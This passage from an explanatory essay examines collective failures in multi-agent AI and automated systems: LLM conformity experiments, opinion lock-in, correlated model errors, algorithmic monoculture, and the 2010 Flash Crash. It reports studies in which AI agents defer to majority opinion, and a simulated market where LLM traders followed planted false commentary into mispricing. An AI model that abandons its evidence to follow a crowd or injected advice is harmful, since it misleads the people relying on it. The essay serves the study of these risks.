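Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark. The people listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics, always tried four and made recommendations. A fair comparison would give people the agents' task. The agents also had no reason to ignore the popularity counts, because no song was the right answer and popularity is reasonable evidence of what other people would like. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the counts influenced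 the agents than that the agents made errors.

### When models conform

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. Under informational influence, people treat others' choices as evidence, as Cleo did. Under normative influence, they conform to win approval or avoid standing out. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tried to separate the two in nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

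In each trial, a model received one private clue about a legal, medical or investment case, along with the opinions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how accurate the clue and each adviser were, which was always the same for both. An ideal reasoner would give each piece of evidence a weight of 1. In the investment task, where accuracy was 70%, the models gave their own clue a weight of 0.85 and each adviser about 0.71. In the legal task, where accuracy was 55%, they gave their own clue 0.81 and each adviser about 1.55. When the evidence was evenly balanced, they sided with their own clue in 61% of the investment trials and 40% of the legal ones.

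The study interprets the legal result as something like social pressure, which appears when the evidence is weak. But the effect is smaller than the weights suggest. Evidence that is 55% accurate carries little information, so a weight of 1.55 amounts to treating the adviser as about 58% accurate. Each level of accuracy appeared with only one subject, so the models may have deferred more because the questions were legal rather than because of the weak evidence. They gave human and AI advisers the same weight, which weakly suggests that they weren't trying to please people.

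According to Hashemi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that a model's uncertainty predicted how readily it conformed, and that conformity rose when more peers agreed and when they sounded confident. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu in which peers who agreed on a wrong answer did more harm than peers who agreed on a right one did good.

Uncertainty would also help explain why herding was so strong in the music experiment. An agent that has seen only 48 titles has almost no information about the songs themselves, so the counts are its best information. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

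### Populations trapped against their own bias

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could change their opinions repeatedly, unlike those in the music experiment, which each acted once. They ran nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", usually with 50 agents that all used the same model. At each step, the simulation picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, even of its own previous answer, and the agents exchanged no arguments.

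Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the fraction of agents supporting A minus the fraction supporting B. It runs from −1, when all support B, to 1, when all support A. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A followed nearly the same rule for almost every model and pair:

P(m) = ½(tanh(β(m + h)) + 1)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and an agent with β = 0 chooses at random. The number h is the agent's bias, which is positive if it prefers A. An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −h, so h is also the size of the majority for B that cancels out a preference for A. In a population with no bias, β is the loop gain near an even split, because a small shift in m changes the agents' expected choices by β times as much.

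When β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses A about 69% of the time if the others are evenly split, but only about 8% of the time if 90% of them support B. A large population that starts with less than about 71% support for B will drift back towards A. One that starts above that level settles at about 94% support for B, even though its members would tend to choose A if the others were evenly split. Physicists call such a state metastable because it can last a long time although another state is more stable. The same equations describe a magnet that stays magnetised against a weak external field.

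This trap can exist only if β is greater than 1 and the size of the bias is below a limit:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The table gives this limit for several values of β and shows how strongly an agent at the limit would prefer A if the others were evenly split.

| β | Largest bias that allows a trap | Chance of choosing A when the others are evenly split |
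| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

A population whose agents strongly prefer A can still stay with B if they also follow the majority strongly. At β = 4, this could happen even though each agent would almost always choose A in an evenly divided group.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary by starting simulations with 95% of the agents holding the opinion they were biased against. The populations generally kept that opinion if the rule predicted a trap and switched to the favored one if it didn't.

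They also tested whether agents added temporarily can change a population's opinion permanently. The model's default was to support "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", and they added 35 agents that always supported the latter to a population of 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents switched and didn't switch back after the 35 had left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents produced only a temporary change. The number of committed agents needed varied widely between pairs of options, and for some pairs it was less than 10% of the population.

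This kind of lock-in is harder to break than the cascade that began with Ada and Ben, which one published test result could end. Cleo knows that people who merely copied their predecessors add no evidence, but the fitted rule weights copiers the same as other supporters, so hundreds of copied opinions can sustain each other.

A 2025 study by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, as summarised by Hashemi and colleagues, found that interacting models spontaneously formed shared conventions and collective biases, and that committed minorities could then shift the whole population's norms. A related 2025 study, cited by De Marzo and colleagues, found that interaction could strengthen, weaken or reverse the models' individual biases.

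The results of the two large experiments seem to conflict on how capability affects herding. De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger model in each of three families tended to follow the majority more strongly, though the difference was pronounced in only one family. Hashemi and colleagues found less herding among more capable models. One likely reason is that De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in models that offered it. Their prompt also contained little besides the list of opinions, so a model that reads its prompt more carefully may follow the list more closely. Nobody has yet shown whether reasoning would reduce β in this setup.

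### Is this "collective misalignment"?

De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for a population that ends up on the opposite side from the one it reaches when it starts evenly split. Their definition doesn't depend on whether either side is harmful, whereas an AI system is usually called misaligned when it pursues something that its designers or users don't want. Their 100 pairs include "cats" and "dogs", "pizza" and "pasta", and many political questions on which reasonable people differ, so a population can meet their definition without being misaligned in the usual sense.

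De Marzo and colleagues go further and write that agents perfectly aligned when tested alone can collectively adopt the opposite position. Their measure of bias doesn't quite test this, because it comes from agents that were shown a list of other agents' opinions. They also didn't ask the agents to do anything dangerous. A model trained to refuse to help with a crime might be so biased towards refusing that no majority of this size could trap it in the opposite position, but the experiment doesn't show whether that's true.

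The lack of memory and argument also matters, because an agent that doesn't know what it supported a moment ago has no position to defend and can respond to almost nothing except the list of opinions. The conformity is fairly robust in this narrow setting. It persisted across five prompt wordings, three levels of randomness and populations of 20 to 500 agents, although a new wording could move particular pairs into or out of the trap. Agents that remember their own reasons might hold out longer, and herding shrank when researchers re-ran other simulations of this type under stricter design rules called PIMMUR.

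So the experiment supports the claim that a population of language models can stay in a state that its members' own bias opposes, even after whatever pushed it there is gone. This claim is narrower than the paper's title. To justify the title's stronger wording, researchers would need a task with a recognisably bad outcome, in which agents could look at evidence and object.

Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to this with a simulated news-checking system. Seven agents that search quickly find a viral story in respected outlets, while three that check more carefully trace it to a retracted paper. A moderating agent weighs their reports and accepts the story, even though the group had the evidence to reject it. Huang and colleagues report that the majority still influenced the moderator when it started out disagreeing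 with them. A secret vote would have helped Ada's successors but not this group, because seven of the ten agents had relied on the same kind of source and were wrong before they heard from anyone else.

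## Errors shared by agents built on the same or similar models

A secret vote stops agents from copying one another, but it beats a single agent only if the voters make different mistakes. The people testing a product in the earlier example met this condition, because one person's bad test didn't make anyone else's more likely. Copies of one language model don't meet it, because they tend to be wrong about the same things even if they never communicate. They are therefore prone to common-mode failures.

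### Why extra agents stop helping

Suppose N agents each forecast next year's inflation, and a bank averages their answers. Each agent's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical size. The errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors is N variances of σ², plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so

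variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second doesn't contain N, so it sets a floor that extra agents can't lower.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models shared errors by giving each agent two random numbers, one common to all the agents, with weight √ρ, and one private, with weight √(1 − ρ). Averaging across agents cancels the private numbers but not the shared one.

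The average of n independent agents has variance σ²/n. The effective number of agents is the n that makes this equal to the variance above:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

However many agents the bank adds, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
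| 0.396 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.679 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The error rate of a majority vote has a similar floor. If each voter is right 70% of the time and errs when the weighted sum of the shared and private numbers is too high, then at ρ = 0.5 the majority will be wrong about 23% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters.

### Ten copies of one forecaster

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlations in the last two rows of the table. The study gave four small open models two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test that focuses on popular misconceptions. The agents ran separately, so none could influence another. Runs of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.679, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different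 models was 0.396, and ten agents with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

They also ran prediction markets, in which agents bet on the answers and the price serves as the group's forecast. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 70% for a single copy. The effective number of agents never rose above 1.5.

A higher effective number of independent agents isn't always an improvement. It is measured relative to the group's own members, so it can rise when they get worse. Agents that guessed at random, for example, would be fully independent but useless. Begin and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.3 to 1.5. The correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 62%.

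Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference tuning, a late stage of training that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. They compared the Tulu 3 models before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Tuning probably makes a model settle on one answer, so its copies repeat the same mistakes. Tuning also raised the larger model's accuracy by ten percentage points, so developers are unlikely to skip it.

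The exact figures may not carry over to other tasks. Begin and colleagues note that questions about misconceptions may inflate the correlation, because models pick up the same misconceptions in training. They tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters.

### Models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard whose multiple-choice questions have three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

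Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were more accurate. On the Hugging Face data, a shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement and a shared company added 6.6. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. The errors of competing companies' models therefore seem to become more similar as the models improve.

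Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

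The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, since the questions covered events as far back as 2019. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78. This check misses any outcome that only one or two of the models had seen, so exposure in training may still have affected the correlation.

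The measure also exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three forecasters who gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, although none made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from surprises that nobody could have predicted. But the Metaculus community's mean squared error on the same questions was about half that of the best model, so better-informed forecasters could have avoided much of the models' error.

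### When a better shared tool lowers total welfare

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. When conditions change, they can all fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than whatever it replaced.

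In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms can use. The evaluators err independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order divides that ranking's probability by 2 for the human evaluators and by 2.2 for the algorithm. A human evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

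| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses a human | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other one does, so both adopt it and get 61.9, when they would have got 62.1 if both had kept their human evaluators. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second, independent evaluator might not make the same mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver.

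The loss here is only about 0.2%. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms' selfish choices of advice can at most halve the total value of the hires, for any number of firms. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

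Similar hiring models can hurt applicants without hurting the firms that use them. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when each firm used a different model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job. In a simulated job market, firms made the best hires when they used the latest models, because the models' greater accuracy outweighed the drawback of being more alike than models picked at random.

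### Traders who read the same commentary

Unlike one-time hiring decisions, trades move a price that agents then react to. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So et al., 2026) studies shared errors in such a market. It splits each agent's trade into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. In a large population, the remainders cancel out if they are independent, but correlation between them leaves the floor derived above.

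Researchers first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general capability tests had more strongly correlated remainders, and a shared provider made no significant difference. Averaging across any number of models couldn't reduce the variance of the remainder below 0.010, about half of the 0.021 for one model. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

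This evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs aren't independent observations. The study lists at most two models from any company, so no more than three pairs shared a provider, too few to rule out an effect of sharing one. Less capable models may also have answered more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if they had the same underlying tendencies.

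The floor is ρσ², so it depends on the variance σ² as well as the correlation ρ. If a better model doubles ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 but cuts σ² by two thirds, the floor falls by a third. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability could reduce σ², but they tested only the correlation, so they haven't shown that more capable models raise the floor.

They then simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Agents running on a single model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, with five runs per condition. Each agent received a noisy signal of the true value, and the price followed that value more closely as language models replaced noise traders. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value ranged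 from 1.3 for Gemini to 2.1 for Sonnet, which traded most cautiously. Similar behaviour helped here because the agents had sound information.

In the last experiment, every agent read eight comments per round, all claiming the signal was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower estimate. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's trades, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% for all three models when the commentary was vague and mixed. Each condition had just three runs, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

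It's less clear that similarity between the models caused the damage. The agents followed explicit, unanimous false advice, and a varied group of models or people might have done the same. Ross and colleagues never mixed different language models in one market, which would have helped to test this. Their theory distinguishes errors shared within a model family from errors that all agents share because of their surroundings, and it predicts that mixing families reduces only the first kind. False commentary that everyone reads causes the second kind, so giving agents different sources of information would probably protect this market better than giving them different models.

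### How much agreement is too much

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that people must decide how much agreement to expect before they can call any amount excessive. This argument bears on the study of 71 and 349 models, which Garg had co-written, and on the hiring model, which Raghavan had co-written.

Suppose every model gets 95% of the questions right on the easy half of a test and 25% right on the hard half. Two models that answer independently within each half still have an error correlation of 0.51 over the whole test, because both do badly on the hard half. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with a baseline that accounts for the difficulty of each answer option. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

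That baseline estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look merely hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, and their correlation emerged as other companies' models were added to the data. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

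Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models form clusters that match their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. On HELM, they can't tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to detect monoculture.

The correlation floor also still applies, because the formula uses the raw correlation, whatever its cause. Ten agents that all fail on the hard questions are worth little more than one, even if the questions are hard for everyone. The cause does affect the remedy, since a different model may help if the agents' errors come from their shared training, but probably won't if the questions are hard for any model.

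### What mixing models buys

Based on the figures from the prediction-market study, two agents from different models are equivalent to 1.43 independent forecasters, almost as many as 100 copies of one model (1.47). Three agents from different models are equivalent to 1.67. If the models are about equally accurate, adding an agent from a second model is therefore much more efficient than adding more copies of the first.

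*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a majority vote among three versions of AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it could have if the models' errors had been independent, and the gain depended heavily on which models the researchers combined.

Combining different models sometimes barely improves accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that different models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging them removed the random variation but left the shared bias. In *Do Large Language Models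 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model scored 91%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was right.

Whether two models come from the same developer is a poor guide to whether they will make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing one judge's verdicts with another system's gave the largest improvement, 10 percentage points, where their errors were least alike, although the study compared only six arrangements. An operator who wants models that make different errors therefore has to measure their errors on the task itself.

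Assigning roles takes fewer resources. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic and domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a detectable loss of accuracy. Retraining the same base model with a different random seed seems to help less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), adding a second model retrained this way to a panel of AI judges raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11.

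Firms that share a tool can still get some of the benefit of using different models, because the tool can combine several. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes simulations in which firms that all used one such tool hired slightly better people than firms that each used a separate model. But an applicant whom the combined tool underrates would still do badly at every firm that uses it.

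Mixing different models can't supply evidence that all of them lack. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a small group of qualified applicants who are missing from the training data. If the group makes up 0.1% of all applicants, about 37% of random samples of 1,000 will contain none of its members. Every model trained on such a sample may reject the whole group, however many models there are, and only new data can correct that.

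## Crashes in automated markets and failures too fast for people

Trading programs that share no code and never communicate can still trigger each other's trades, because each one reacts to prices that the others move. In the best-documented case, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, with no economic news to explain either move.

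### Minute by minute

The trouble started in the market for E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in their price. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion.

Staff at two US regulators, the SEC for shares and the CFTC for futures, investigated and published the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its main findings in *The Flash Crash* and add their own study of the trading records. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) study the same minutes using the order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell.

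| New York time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell. |
| About 2:41 | Share indices, already more than 4% down since the previous day, start to fall steeply along with the E-mini. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by about 1.7% in roughly 15 seconds. |
| 2:45:28 | Standing offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts. The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
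| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent. They had cost $39.98 three minutes earlier and return to $39.51 by 2:50. |
| 2:55 to 3:08 | The E-mini returns to about its earlier level (accounts differ on when). |

The crash spread to individual shares partly through arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell it, or a close equivalent, where it is more expensive. They bought E-minis from the fund's program and at the same time sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-minis. These trades shifted selling pressure from the futures market to the share market.

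Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, and these orders met hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchange's owner, CME Group, argued that its futures market stayed orderly while the share market was in crisis. This is a fair description of the minutes after the pause, but not of the moment when less than 1% of the morning's buy orders were left.

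### Where the loop gain passed 1

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume (the number of contracts traded), whatever the price. It would therefore sell more when trading was heavy, but high volume does not necessarily mean that the market can absorb more sales. That depends on liquidity, the ability to sell without moving the price much.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within thousandths of a second, bought many of the fund's contracts. They rarely hold anything for long, so after several minutes they sold again, often to each other, and the fund's program counted all of these trades as volume. According to the official report, in the 14 seconds to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

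Suppose each contract that the program sells leads to k contracts of trading within a minute, including the resales. The program then sells 0.09k more contracts in the next minute, which makes 0.09k its loop gain. The gain exceeds 1 only if each contract sold leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading. Total trading was only about 11 times the program's sales, so unless volume was growing quickly, the gain could have reached 1 only if the program had caused practically every trade in the market. The program probably sped up the selling without creating a self-sustaining loop by itself.

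The price was part of a more dangerous loop:

price falls → holders sell and buyers withdraw → each sale moves the price further → price falls again

The gain of this loop is the number of contracts traders sell in response to a 1% fall, multiplied by the percentage fall each sale causes. If the effect of a sale is inversely proportional to the number of standing buy orders, each sale lowered the price about 100 times as much at 2:45:28 as at the start of the day. A selling response that gave a harmless gain of 0.01 in the morning would then have given a gain of about 1.

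Nobody has measured the gain directly, but there is some evidence of it in the price. The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause, an average of about 1.4% a minute. In the last 15 seconds it was falling at nearly 7% a minute. A fall that accelerates without news suggests a gain above 1, so the gain probably passed 1 some time after 2:41 and was well above it just before the pause. The acceleration isn't proof, because a steady seller would also push the price down faster and faster if buyers were leaving for reasons unrelated to the fall.

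During the five-second pause, traders could place and cancel orders but not trade, which broke the loop. Aldrich and colleagues point to another event at nearly the same time that may help explain the recovery. Reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labelled late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away while they couldn't trust the data and returned once they could see from the label which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and allow that the recovery may have needed the pause as well.

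### Four explanations

The official report attributes the crash to a large automated sale at a time when traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce. It also notes that in the 12 months before the crash, the same fund company had made an E-mini sale at least as large, using manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time. The company needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, and no crash followed. On 6 May it sold that many in about 20 minutes. The days differed in other ways, but the comparison is good evidence that the speed of the sale mattered.

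Nanex, a market-data company, objected that the fund's program had only placed offers and waited for buyers, which would have put much less pressure on the price. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite trading data from the seller showing that about half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

Other people blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at more than 15,000 accounts and picked out those that traded throughout the day without building up large holdings. They labelled the 16 most active "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They compared each group's purchases with price changes, second by second, from 3 to 6 May. The relationship between purchases and price changes shifted for the market makers as prices fell in the crash, but hardly changed for the high-frequency traders.

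This finding does not rule out that the fast traders contributed to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about causes, but their data suggest that the fast traders' normal behaviour could make a fall worse. On the three ordinary days, these 16 accounts did about 34% of the selling in which a trader accepts a buyer's standing offer, and 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the best available offer dropped. They were fast enough to sell just before the price moved, and they continued to do so during the crash. Like the agents in the invented market, they followed the same rule in calm and in crisis. The rule led to a crash in that market because of the number of agents following it, and in this one because of the shortage of buyers.

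The fast traders also couldn't have absorbed the fund's sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Shortly before the pause, the price dropped sharply as the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier.

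*The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, emphasises the links between markets. A seller of E-minis normally reaches buyers of SPY too, because arbitrageurs connect the two markets. If arbitrage stops, the seller reaches only E-mini buyers and pushes the price down much further. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same share on different exchanges moved apart seconds before the crash. Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, in INSEAD Knowledge, adds that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

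Because the links had broken, the fund's sale also hurt the fund itself. It sold most of its contracts after arbitrage had failed, and at one point E-minis cost over 1% less than the equivalent SPY units. Yueshen estimates that this cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. But the order of events doesn't show that broken arbitrage caused the crash, because the same delayed data that may have scared off buyers could also have scared off arbitrageurs. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

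The fourth explanation is fraud. Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, practised spoofing, placing orders he intended to cancel to give a false impression of supply or demand. In 2015, the CFTC alleged that his spoofing had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. According to Hedgeweek, the later court order found that he ran a spoofing program for almost four and a half hours on 6 May. The program's orders, worth $170 million to over $200 million, made up 20–29% of all offers to sell in the E-mini order book.

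In the settlement, Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book on several days, including the day of the crash. The CFTC's *Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay More than $38 Million in Monetary Sanctions* describes the penalties. The settlement avoided a trial, as the *Consent Order* states, so no court tested the claim about the crash against opposing evidence. In 2020, a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention after he had helped the government identify other market cheats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*.

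Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash. His orders were mostly far from the current price, and across several days the researchers found almost no connection between order-book imbalances that far from the price and later price changes. Researchers can't rule out that his orders caused some other program to leave the market earlier in the afternoon, because they don't have the code of the programs that were running.

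The evidence is strongest for the conditions that all of these accounts share: a large seller that ignored the price, few buyers, and firms in between that could hold only a small fraction of what the seller wanted to sell. The evidence is much weaker on whether broken arbitrage or spoofed orders were necessary. IESE's *Market liquidity* (2026) summarises recent work by the economists Giovanni Cespa and Xavier Vives, who also don't find one event that fully explains the crash. There may be no such event, since if the loop gain was already close to 1, a small contribution from any of these causes could have pushed it above 1.

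### Crashes that last less than a second

The Flash Crash was slow enough for people to watch. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for much shorter events. They counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 15 per trading day.

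A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that she is in trouble, and the researchers used this as their benchmark for human speed. They found that the statistical pattern of crash sizes changed for events shorter than about a second. They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines only, in which many programs compete and nobody can intervene.

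Their explanation resembles the minority game, in which agents with short memories crowd onto the same side. A program that has to act within milliseconds can process only a little information, so it has few possible strategies. If programs far outnumber strategies, many programs will buy or sell at the same moment. More varied programs might not be possible at that speed, so the crowding would be a direct result of acting so fast.

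*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) proposes a simpler cause. American rules generally require an exchange to respect better prices on other exchanges, but they protect only the best price on each one. An intermarket sweep order tells an exchange to trade at once without checking elsewhere. A trader who uses one must send orders to the best prices on the other exchanges at the same time, but can ignore the second-best prices there.

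Suppose one exchange has offers to buy 100 shares at $20.00, another 100 at $19.99, and so on down by the cent. A sweep order to sell 2,000 shares uses up 20 of these offers and ends at $19.81, even if other exchanges have thousands of buyers at $19.99. The price has fallen 19 times in a row and lost 0.95%, so this counts as a crash, although a single order caused it without a crowd or feedback.

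Golub and colleagues studied the four most volatile months of the same period and concluded that heavy use of sweep orders, combined with the scattering of trade across many exchanges, caused the crashes. Their account has the advantage that they could identify sweep orders from labels in the trade records, whereas Johnson and colleagues had to infer competition between programs from prices, which don't show who traded.

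Both explanations can be true of the same crash, because other programs may cancel their offers when they detect a sweep. But the difference matters for whether machines form a new kind of population. People can't react within half a second, so an event that short is "machine-only" by definition, whether it involves 500 programs or one. To show that machines form such a population, researchers would need records that identify the accounts, like the ones Kirilenko and colleagues had for the E-mini, and would have to find many independent sellers in a typical sub-second crash. Johnson and colleagues also found that these events became more common as the 2008 financial crisis approached, but this is weak support because volatile markets tend to produce more large moves at every timescale.

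### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

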